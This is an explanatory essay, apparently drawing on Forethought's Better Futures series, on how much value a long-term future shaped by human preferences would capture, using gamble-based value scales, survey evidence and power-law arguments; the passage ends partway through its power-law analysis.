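# The Expected Value of a Long-Term Future Directed by Human Preferences

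## The question and how the value of a future is measured

Humanity may last for a very long time and gain far more control over matter and energy than it has today. If so, the contents of the far future could depend mainly on what people want. Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, disagree about how good such a future would be. Some expect it to be close to the best possible. Others expect it to have only a tiny fraction of the value it could have had, even if everyone living in it is content.

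A long-term future is human-directed if its main features result from what humans and their descendants want. "Descendants" here may include people with heavily altered bodies, or minds that run on computers. A future would not be human-directed if, for example, institutions drifted into a form that nobody chose, the fastest-spreading groups won the competition for the stars, or beings with other goals took charge. The expected value of a human-directed future is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

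We want to know the sign of that average, meaning whether a human-directed future is better than nothing at all, and its size compared with what was possible. The captured share of a future is its value as a fraction of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A future could be plainly good and still capture only a billionth of the available value. The average can also be negative even when the future will very probably be good. Suppose nine outcomes in ten capture a tenth of the possible value, and the remaining one is as bad as the best future is good. The average is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

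The captured share matters in practice because people must divide their attention between raising it and improving the odds of survival. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) multiplies the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century by the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance is 80% and the captured share is 10%, figures he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing all the risk would increase it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising the captured share to 1 while leaving the risk alone would bring the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising the share from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk. This arithmetic leaves out how hard each factor is to change, and MacAskill thinks the captured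 share is probably the harder of the two.

### Value as a gamble

It is not obvious what it means for one future to be twice as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give the phrase a meaning by way of gambles. Take some future F that is better than extinction, and set it beside a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. When p is close to 1, the gamble is better than F. When p is close to 0, F is better. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which the two are equally good, and that probability is the value of F:

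v(F) = p, where F is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. If it is worth 0.1, the equivalent chances are 10% and 90%.

The scale runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which makes it roughly the best of ten thousand equally likely futures. The probabilities are those of an observer who knows far more than anyone alive but still cannot predict chaotic processes. The ranking depends on a moral view. Someone who cares only about happiness and someone who cares mostly about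 wilderness will put different futures at the top, and each will measure a future's value as a share of the value of their own best feasible future.

The same method assigns negative values to futures worse than extinction. We mix such a future with the best feasible one until the mixture is exactly as good as extinction. If the mixture then has a chance q of the best future and 1 − q of the bad one, the bad future is worth −q/(1 − q). It is worth −1 if the chances are even, and −99 if the mixture needs a 99% chance of the best future. Values can't go much above 1, because the best feasible future defines the top of the scale, but they have no comparable lower limit.

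Not every moral view allows this kind of measurement. The method rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which they stated for a person's preferences and which Moorhouse and MacAskill apply to moral betterness. A view has to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
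- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that no probability could offset it.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

Completeness is probably the easiest of these to doubt. Someone might think that a future of contemplative monasteries and a future of restless exploration are both fine, but that neither is better and they are not equally good. The two authors concede that completeness is a very substantive assumption, and they mostly set aside the views that reject it. They do not assume consequentialism, the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. A person can think a gamble is the more valuable prospect and still think it wrong to stake other people's lives on it.

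Moorhouse and MacAskill define two thresholds on the scale. They call a future mostly-great if its value is above 0.5, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if its value is above 0.9. They attach no special importance to either threshold. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

Defining value this way makes a low captured share a stronger claim than it may sound. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. People bargain instead of going to war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. If this future is worth less than 0.5, a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Most people would probably reject the coin flip, and if they are judging value correctly, the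 common-sense utopia is already mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their low estimate is not intuitively obvious, and they argue for it on other grounds. Anyone who puts the captured share at one in a hundred thousand must accept that a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as the world in question for certain.

### A small share can still be a wonderful world

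One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that future people will modify themselves and their children so heavily, and evolutionary pressure will select their beliefs so strongly, that the future should be neutral in expectation. This confuses how much of the possible value the future captures with whether the future is good or bad overall. If future people want very different things from what is valuable, they may well miss most of the value, but the average would be zero only if they made almost nothing good or enough that is bad to cancel the good.

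Moorhouse replied that the essays leave out futures worse than nothing only to keep the argument focused. He and MacAskill do not consider such futures very unlikely in absolute terms, or unworthy of attention. He also warned that describing a future as a tiny fraction as good as the best one can give the mistaken impression that it is empty. Our own world without its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real.

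A future can be very good and still capture only a tiny share of the value that was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, and the other galaxies would otherwise be empty, then an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would capture one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. It would still be far better than anything in history. The captured share measures how much value was given up, which helps when choosing between possible futures, but it is a poor guide to what living in one of them would be like.

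### What might carry the value

The scale works with any moral view that meets the four conditions, so it leaves open which things are good. Much of the disagreement about what is good concerns wellbeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to them. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire or preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or perhaps what they would want after suitable reflection. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship also improve a life, beyond the pleasure they bring.

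At present these theories mostly recommend the same things, since money, health and education tend to serve all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to break down once people can design minds. A being could be permanently blissful without friendship or worthwhile thoughts, or have all its preferences satisfied and feel almost nothing. Someone with a mistaken theory can be right about what improves wellbeing today because the theories agree, but could then be wrong about the value of nearly everything humanity builds.

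Some people also value things that benefit nobody. A person who thinks beauty has value in itself would see some value in a world that contained only a Vermeer painting, with no one to see it, while a welfarist, who values only wellbeing, would see none. The dispute could apply to a great deal of physical matter, because people may want to keep planets wild or preserve monuments whether or not any creature benefits.

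Measuring the value of a future also requires a way to add up many lives. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. With fixed resources, a vast number of modest lives can therefore be worth more than a small number of splendid ones. Other views count only the wellbeing above some critical level, or give weight to the average as well as the total.

Realists and antirealists disagree about what makes any of these answers correct. Moral realism, as MacAskill uses the term, is the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. Antirealists deny this. An antirealist can still ask about the captured share by replacing "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I would have after an ideal process of reflection". But if two people would still disagree after ideal reflection, the same future can have a different captured share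 for each of them, with no further fact to settle which is right.

Digital minds and hedonium, which may not exist yet, come up throughout the debate. A digital mind is a mind running on a computer, and it may or may not be conscious. If people create such minds, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to greatly outnumber biological beings, so even a small mistake about their welfare would be repeated across a huge population. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Its makers would have no reason to include memory, language or a sense of self unless pleasure depended on them. For a hedonist who holds the total view, turning a galaxy into hedonium could be the best possible use of it, though many other people see that as a waste.

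### From resources to a captured share

Comparing futures requires converting what people do with their resources into a single number. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value, without limit, as long as they are used equally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on such views, at large enough scales, each parcel of resources adds value independently of the rest. The captured share can then be derived in a few steps.

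Let R be all the resources humanity could reach. Suppose people put a share s₁ of them to one use, s₂ to another, and so on, and that each use yields a value v₁, v₂, … per unit of resources. The total value is R × (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …). If everything went to the best use, with value v* per unit, the total would be R × v*. Dividing the first total by the second makes R drop out:

captured share = sum over uses of (share of resources × value per unit relative to the best use)

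The best use of resources has a relative value of 1, unreached or idle resources have a relative value of 0, and a use that is worse than nothing has a negative relative value. On a linear view, the result equals the number the gamble would give, provided that the best feasible future puts all resources to the best use. A future at the 99.99th percentile might fall short of that, in which case the formula understates the captured share.

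The formula fails if the parcels' values cannot be assessed separately and then added together. If variety is valuable in itself, the millionth copy of a perfect life is worth less than the first. If equality matters, the value of one region depends on how people live in others. If total value has an upper limit, a modest fraction of the resources may be enough to approach it.

The sample allocation is an invented division of resources for testing different assumptions on the same future. It is not a forecast, and its percentages are not based on evidence. In it, 70% of all resources support human-like lives, biological or digital, of roughly the kind people now hope for. Another 20% goes to things that people keep for their own sake, such as wild planets, monuments and holy places. Neglected digital workers, which are digital minds that people run for their output without attending to their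 welfare, receive 9%. The last 1% goes to whatever use is best on the moral view in question. A hedonist might choose hedonium, and an objective list theorist might choose lives rich in friendship and understanding.

The relative values below are equally invented, and serve only to show how the sum works.

| Use | Share of resources | Relative value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
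| Things kept for their own sake | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Neglected digital workers | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| The best use | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Captured share | | | 0.38 |

With these numbers, the future falls short of mostly-great. The zero for the digital workers could mean that they are not conscious, or that the good and the bad in their lives cancel out. If they instead suffer, and a unit of resources spent on them is as bad as a unit spent on the best use is good, their row contributes −0.09 and the captured share drops to 0.29. The relative value of human-like lives matters far more. Each 0.1 added to it raises the total by 0.07, which is seven times what the best use contributes, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would make the future mostly-great.

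## If most of what people want is about equally valuable

If the things people want differ little in moral value, it hardly matters whether they fill the galaxies with farming villages or with universities, because either would secure most of the value available. This flat case makes the most hopeful assumption about how value is spread. Testing it requires some idea of what people want, but the evidence is thin. All of it comes from people alive today, mostly students or online volunteers answering hypothetical questions.

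### Pleasure and contact with reality

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974. It gives its users any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they don't remember plugging in. Nozick asked whether we would plug in. Someone who wanted only pleasure should say yes. When Dan Weijers put Nozick's original version to students, 84% said no, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick’s experience machine* (2018), 71% of participants given a shorter version refused.

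That seems to make it less likely that people will choose to make hedonium, but small changes to the question change the answers a lot. Felipe De Brigard told philosophy students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% when reality was a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without altering what they perceive, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. When Weijers asked another group to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had enjoyed herself most there, 55% chose the machine for her.

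Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why people refuse to plug in. It probably explains many of the refusals, but it can't be the full explanation. More than half of De Brigard's students would have left the only life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about, whereas status quo bias alone would have kept them where they were. In an experiment by Rowland, over 90% of participants chose a life in touch with reality over an equally pleasant one that wasn't. But they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, so some may have used reality only to break a tie.

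Many people refused for reasons Nozick had asked them to ignore. About a third of the refusals in Weijers's study came from people who disregarded the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Philosophers discount such answers because they want to know what is good for the person in the machine, but some of the answers help predict what people will build. A parent who stays out of the machine for the sake of a child wants something besides pleasure. The fear of a breakdown is less useful, since it would presumably fade once a civilisation's machines had worked for a thousand years.

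Status quo bias also makes it risky to assume that future people will answer as people do today. Descendants who grow up in simulated worlds may be as attached to them as we are to ours. I would infer from these experiments that many people now care about more than how their lives feel, but not much about which kinds of life people will eventually prefer.

### Whether more happy people would be better

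People might also fill the future with happy lives because they think such lives improve the world. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, almost all recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one, 157 Americans imagined adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people, each neither happy nor unhappy overall. They rated the change 5.06 on average, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. In another experiment, with 369 participants, the average was 5.64 when the world had been empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people.

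These answers conflict with the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that it is good to make existing people happier but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. Similarly, in an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, nearly 75% of participants thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider both the possible happiness and the possible suffering in the child's life.

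But people can think an extra happy person is good without wanting as many as possible. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 participants which of two blissful civilisations they preferred, one ten times as large as the other. Both would last for millions of years, have several Earth-like planets and face no shortages or overcrowding. Participants answered on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation.

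| Choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million people | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion people | 3.71 |

By the last comparison, the average participant slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. Participants' median ideal size was 1.5 million. Some said they worried about overcrowding, though the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere, so a participant could consistently have wanted a civilisation of 1.5 million and a great many others like it.

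If people kept these preferences, they might leave most of the universe empty. But people who are able to settle other galaxies may care more about scale than the survey's respondents, who were paid 45 cents. People can also judge one world better than another without wanting to spend anything to bring it about.

### Attitudes to digital minds

If most future minds run on computers, it will matter a great deal whether people care how those minds fare. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, perhaps including pleasure and pain. The median member of the public gave a 60% chance that such systems would exist by 2100, and the median researcher gave 70%.

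On average, both groups would have needed to be roughly 60% confident that an AI system had experiences before giving it some moral consideration. Both were divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake. Support for protecting them was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of the researchers agreed, and 59% disagreed.

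Few respondents will have thought hard about these questions before. The survey couldn't separate concern for the AI systems from concern for the humans around them, so even support for regulation is weak evidence of whether people want digital minds to flourish. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that survey answers may not reliably predict what people do when they have competing priorities.

Experts disagree about how public opinion on digital minds will change. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, 50 of the 67 participants estimated what proportion of citizens will think digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The median estimate was 50%, but estimates varied widely. Some participants expected people to become more protective after interacting directly with digital minds that seem sentient. They also suggested that concern for AI welfare may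 be a luxury good, which people buy more of as they get richer. That suggestion is the most relevant to a distant future of abundance, though it is a conjecture about behavior that nobody has observed.

### Why the flat case is attractive

The flat case would make this uncertainty about wants much less important. If every use people make of their resources has a relative value of at least m, then by the formula for the captured share, that share is at least m, however they divide the resources. If m is 0.8, a civilisation of gardeners and one of mathematicians both capture at least 80% of the possible value. We could therefore be right that the future will go well even if we are wrong about which one our descendants will prefer.

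A future's value is compared with that of the best possible use of the same resources, including uses that nobody wants. The flat case therefore requires the things people want to be close in value to that best use, and not only to each other. If friendship, scholarship and wild nature were all exactly a thousandth as valuable as hedonium, a society devoted to them would capture a thousandth of the possible value.

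The moral outlook that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism" comes close to this view. An easygoing liberal cares that people get to live the lives they want and isn't too concerned about what they choose. On this view, material abundance and personal freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. Common-sense utopia, the world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people, provides both, so an easygoing liberal would see little left to improve. Its inhabitants can live on Earth or elsewhere and choose among many cultures, while science and technology continue to advance without endangering anyone.

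The outlook is appealing because it fits the way many people judge societies today and does not require future people to discover and act on some obscure moral truth. But it conflicts with many ordinary moral views. Someone who thinks a good life requires the right faith or traditional family roles may consider a society a serious failure if most people in it want neither, even if it is free and wealthy.

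Scale is also a difficulty. A hundred billion people could live within a single solar system. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, their world has even less of the possible value than an ideal society filling the Milky Way would. An easygoing liberal who thinks their world is near the best possible has to deny that value grows this way. Someone who accepts that it does can still believe that most of what people want is about equally valuable, but must also expect people to use nearly all the resources within reach.

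Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the intuition behind easygoing liberalism is unreliable. People often think one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find plenty left to want. Ideal societies may seem just within reach for the same reason. I find this only mildly persuasive. Wanting a bigger house after getting used to a new one doesn't show that the new one was only a small fraction as good as a house could be. And as they recognise, a society might miss most of its potential even if nobody in it is discontented.

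### If our wants determine what is valuable

Antirealists have a more fundamental argument for the flat case. If there are no moral facts apart from what people value, it is odd to say that humanity wants the wrong things. On this view, wanting something is what makes it valuable, so nothing could be worth vastly more than we think it is. In the simplest version of this argument, a human-directed future goes well almost by definition.

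The simplest version fails because people disagree. Suppose ten groups each control a tenth of the resources, and each values its own way of life at 1 and everyone else's at 0.1. Every group uses its resources exactly as it wants, but by each group's standards the captured share is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If each group instead values the others' ways of life at 0.8, the captured share rises to 0.82. So the argument's success depends on how highly people value what others choose, which antirealism doesn't settle. People who value most ways of life highly can expect a good result by their own standards, but someone who values hedonium far above anything else can't, even if no moral fact proves them right.

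People can also be wrong about their own values. An antirealist can accept that someone who has chased fame for years may discover that they actually cared about the company of friends. If value depends on what people would want after careful reflection, what they want now may be a poor guide to it. The mistake could be very large if people divide up the galaxies according to their unreflective wants. I think disagreement and error together are enough reason to reject the claim that getting what we want guarantees a good future.

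A subtler antirealist argument, which is harder to answer, is that human values developed on Earth in response to earthly things and may not be precise about anything very strange. Consider hedonium and a close variant that looks much the same from outside but runs different computations and produces far less pleasure. A hedonist thinks it matters enormously which of the two fills a galaxy. Most other people may not care, even after hearing every argument and learning everything about how the two work. If so, the value they place on an outcome does not increase with the amount of pleasure in it the way it does for a hedonist. That removes the main reason to think that hedonium must be far more valuable, by their values, than a galaxy of ordinary happy lives.

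This is the best support I know for the flat case. It explains why familiar goods might be near the top in value without appealing to luck. The experience machine experiments also somewhat support it. Acceptance was 29% for a machine but 53% for a pill, so people's views about artificial bliss can't be very firm.

However, thinking about strange cases can settle people's views, and sometimes changes them. Someone might start by giving insects no weight and end up believing that all insect life together matters more than the human species. It is hard to tell whether they have discovered what they really care about or talked themselves into a new view. Caviola and colleagues found that prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for populations with better total welfare. The populations were human, so this doesn't show how people would come to feel about hedonium, but it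 is a reason not to assume that reflection would leave our views about unfamiliar worlds unchanged.

The argument also depends on indifference meaning that two things are equally good, but it may often mean that a person has no view about how they compare. Suppose someone says that a galaxy of hedonium and a galaxy of human lives are equally good. We then add one more wonderful planet to the human galaxy. If they thought the two were equal, they should now prefer the human galaxy. If they still have no preference, they had no view about how the galaxies compare. Their preferences then violate completeness, one of the conditions for measuring value by gambles, so the share of possible value that the future captures is undefined for them. This doesn't make a human-directed future bad, but it doesn't support the claim that such a future captures 80% or 90% of the possible value.

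So the argument works for people who, after reflection, would judge familiar goods and the strangest alternatives to be about equally good, but not at all for committed hedonists. There may be many people in the first group, but we can't tell how many from the surveys.

### Whether human minds are near the optimum

A realist could also reach the flat case if human brains happened to be about the best things anyone could make. This seems doubtful because matter can form so many other kinds of mind. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The same number would make 430 rat brains or the nervous systems of some 285 million nematode worms, which have 302 neurons each. People disagree about which of these would be most valuable. With a thousand times as many neurons, we could make a thousand human brains or a single gigantic one, and engineers who design minds from scratch would have far more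 options.

Evolution shaped our brains to help our ancestors survive and reproduce. If value is independent of human wishes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains had the best size and design for producing it. The coincidence is less remarkable if, for example, value depends on knowledge and friendship, which rules out worms and makes a human brain seem a good candidate. Even then, it is hard to see why a mind with a better memory and a greater capacity for affection wouldn't do better.

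The flat case can hold even if human brains aren't exactly the best. If value falls off gently on either side of the peak, brains that are slightly too small or badly wired could still have a relative value of 0.9. But the comparison is per unit of resources, including everything needed to keep a mind going. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses roughly 20. Suppose only the brain's activity has value and no other design does better. A copy of the brain that ran on 20 watts without a body would then be five times as valuable per watt as the embodied person, whose relative value would be 0.2.

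Someone who values embodied human life for its own sake will reject the premise, and can reasonably do so. But they rate human-like lives highly because those lives are human-like, so their rating still depends on what people want. I think a value near 0.9 is plausible if we judge by what people want, but would otherwise take a lot of luck.

### The sample allocation with nearly equal values

Suppose that in the sample allocation, human-like lives have a relative value of 0.9, while things kept for their own sake and neglected digital workers each have 0.5. The value for the workers is generous, because it assumes their lives go fairly well even though nobody is looking after their welfare.

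| Use | Share of resources | Relative value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Things kept for their own sake | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Neglected digital workers | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| The best use | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Captured share | | | 0.785 |

The future is comfortably mostly-great, although only 1% of the resources go to the best use. The invented percentages hardly affect that result, because no use has a value below 0.5, so no division of the resources could bring the captured share below 0.5. The share could fall below 0.5 if people left resources idle. For example, if they used only half of what they could reach and divided that half in the same proportions, the share would fall to about 0.39.

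The result is much more sensitive to the relative values, especially the value of human-like lives. With the other values fixed, the future is no longer mostly-great if human-like lives are worth less than about 0.49. The next table shows the results when the larger items have lower values and the best use stays at 1.

| Human-like lives | Things kept for their own sake | Neglected digital workers | Captured share |
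|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.785 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.249 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

People make the same choices in every row. In the last row, what they do with 99% of their resources is worth slightly less than what they do with the remaining 1%.

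## If a few things are worth vastly more than everything else

The flat case assumes that most of what people want has about the same value. Suppose instead that a few of the things they want are worth millions or trillions of times as much as the rest. Tyler John, a philosopher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, defends a version of this view, which he calls "Moral Power Laws". At its most pessimistic, the view implies that a human-directed future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value, or one part in a hundred billion billion.

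The hypothesis concerns the things people want for their own sake and would promote or preserve. A chart can show these things from left to right in order of increasing moral value, with more width for the things people want more strongly. The height of the line shows how valuable each thing is. In the flat case, the line is nearly level. If the hypothesis is true, the line stays close to zero for almost the whole width of the chart and then rises sharply at the far right.

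A power law is one kind of hockey stick. The proportion of things with a value above x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 2, things ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare. With a smaller α, valuable things become rare more slowly, so the tail is heavier. No real distribution of value could follow a power law forever, because there is a limit to what a given amount of matter and energy can do, so some use of it must be the best. The exact shape of the distribution matters less than how valuable the average use is compared with the best one.

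### From wider options to a low captured share

The argument for a low captured share has five steps:

1. As technology improves, biology and scarcity constrain people less, and what they want shapes the world more.
2. The range of things they could make becomes enormous.
3. A few of those things yield vastly more value per unit of resources than the others.
4. People mostly want other things, because their tastes developed on Earth for reasons unrelated to what is most valuable.
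5. They do not later come to agree on what is most valuable and pursue it.

A civilisation that reaches another star could use it in a wide range of ways. It could leave the planets alone as a home for living things, or build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of machines that captures most of the star's light. The swarm might run 10²⁰ human minds, a single godlike mind, or 10⁴⁰ momentary flashes of pleasure. It might also run computers that feel nothing and only do research and gather power. Each option has thousands of close variants, and cultures many light years apart could come to prefer very different ones.

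The important gap is between the best use of resources and the uses people are likely to choose. More options make the best option better, but they don't stop people from choosing it. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't show that people are unlikely to choose a valuable one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares that inference to claiming that General Motors is unlikely to produce a working car because almost no arrangement of matter is a working car. The hypothesis is defined to cover only things people want, but some of the examples used to support it involve things that hardly anyone wants.

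The argument therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. The third would fail if people, after reflection, were indifferent between hedonium and the strange things that resemble it. The fifth is needed because the shape of the distribution wouldn't matter if everyone came to want whatever was best.

### Where such large differences could come from

Defenders of the hypothesis think that if we had to spend 86 billion neurons on one human, 430 rats or 285 million worms, one of these options would probably be far more valuable than the other two. (One version of the illustration has 86 billion worms, which would leave each worm with a single neuron.)

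Whether that is true depends on how a mind's value grows with its size. Suppose a mind with n neurons has value proportional to n^k. A fixed number of neurons makes fewer minds if each is larger, so the value per neuron is proportional to n^(k−1). The table gives each option's value relative to one human.

| Value of a mind | One human | 430 rats | 285 million worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every mind (k = 0) | 1 | 430 | 285 million |
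| Proportional to neurons (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to neurons squared (k = 2) | 1 | 1/430 | 1/285 million |

The middle row is the flat case, and it rests on a fairly natural assumption. Small departures from that assumption don't produce a power law either. If k is 1.1, the human is worth only about seven times as much as the worms. The gap becomes extreme when k is far from 1 or the minds differ enormously in size. The star that could run 10²⁰ human minds could instead run one mind with all of their neurons. That mind would be worth 100 times as much as the human minds combined if k is 1.1, and 10²⁰ times if k is 2. But something so large may be physically unable to work as one mind, because a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit.

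Hedonists have a second argument for a very large number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that computers at the physical limit could perform the same computations as brains while using matter about 10²⁰ times as efficiently. The gain in energy efficiency may be much smaller. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that runs on 20 watts, like a brain, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ such operations a second, the machine could perform at most about seven million times as many. Colder surroundings, or computers that avoid erasing information, could raise that figure.

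Even a gain of 10²⁰ would not by itself make the captured share tiny, because people have other reasons to prefer efficient computers. John expects about three quarters of everything to be computers anyway, so converting the remaining quarter would make the future only a third better. Digital people could run on the same hardware as hedonium, so the difference in value would come from how they use it. A human mind spends most of its activity on sight, memory, movement and the like, and feels intense pleasure only occasionally. A hedonist who cut away everything inessential might gain another few orders of magnitude. A digital human life would then be worth perhaps a thousandth as much as hedonium on the same hardware, which is far more than 10⁻²⁰.

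Animals are a present-day example. Someone who gives weight to insects as well as farmed and wild animals might think that animals account for 99.9999% of all the value in the world. Most people care little about any of them, so on this view the part of the world they do care about would hold one millionth of the total. Nobody has measured these proportions, and anyone who gives animals no weight will see no gap. Unlike hedonium, animals would hold so much of the total because there are so many of them, and it doesn't follow that an insect yields more value per unit of resources than a person.

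Some views that have nothing to do with pleasure are just as demanding. Suppose value comes from variety, and exact copies add nothing. A thousand identical spheres are then worth a thousandth as much as a thousand spheres that each differ by a single electron. A civilisation that copied one perfect life a trillion times would capture a trillionth of the value of a trillion different lives. Few people who value variety would care about an electron, though, and a more moderate view would count only interesting differences between lives. The share of possible value captured would then depend on how many interestingly different lives people choose to create, and a free society might create a great many.

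Other views rank some goods above any amount of others. John Stuart Mill held that the pleasures of the intellect and imagination are of a higher kind than bodily pleasures. If no quantity of the lower kind can make up for losing any of the higher, a civilisation that narrowly misses the higher kind loses almost everything. Strictly, such a view violates the continuity condition, so we can't use gambles to measure value under it. A rough substitute is to count only the resources that go to the higher good. But human-like lives contain plenty of thought and imagination, so a follower of Mill might count the whole 70% of the sample allocation that supports them. Under views of this sort, the captured share is tiny only if people rarely want the higher good.

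A related worry is that many goods may have sharp borders. A small change to a computer could determine whether a mind running on it is conscious. John suspects that "conscious" is an everyday word without a precise meaning, and that people will therefore have to choose a border among computational properties and will choose different ones. Even if they agreed on a unit of pleasure, they could disagree about what it is worth. One person might count each extra unit equally, while another counts one unit as 1, two as 10 and three as 100. On the second person's scale, an experience with 21 units is worth 10²⁰ times as much as one with a single unit.

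A sharp border means people could easily make a mistake, but it doesn't mean the best things are rare. Half of what people want could still fall on the valuable side. John's second scale does make the best things overwhelmingly valuable, but only for someone who already values pleasure in that way.

### Why linear views demand one use of resources

On a linear view, the arrangement that yields the most value in one parcel of matter also yields the most in the next, so the best feasible future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arrangement might be as large as a planet with a history lasting epochs, or as small as a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Unless two arrangements tie for first place, there is only one to repeat, because variety adds no value in itself on a linear view.

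The better the alternatives are, the less of the universe must go to the best use for the future to be mostly-great. Suppose a share s of all resources goes to the best use and the rest goes to uses worth r times as much. The future then has a share s + (1 − s)r of the possible value, which exceeds one half only if s is greater than (0.5 − r)/(1 − r). If r is 0.4, about 17% of resources must go to the best use. If r is 0.1, the share is 44%, and if r is a millionth, it is almost 50%.

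A linear view therefore requires one specific use only when few of the likely uses are nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is very plausible, partly because civilisation will have an astronomical number of options. They add that being unsure whether the distribution has a heavy tail is enough to make one's expected distribution heavy-tailed.

### The captured share under a power law

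We can estimate what a power law would do to the captured share if people showed no preference for the more valuable goods. Suppose they can make N different goods, whose values per unit of resources are random draws from a Pareto distribution, the standard mathematical form of a power law. Let the lowest possible value be 1 and the exponent be α, with α above 1. The average value of a good is then α/(α − 1). The best of the N goods will typically have a value of around N^(1/α), because that is the level that one good in N exceeds. If people divide their resources evenly, they get the average value everywhere, so:

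captured share ≈ [α/(α − 1)] / N^(1/α)

For a million goods, this gives:

| Exponent α | Average value | Best value | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 100 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | 11 | about 285,000 | 0.004% |

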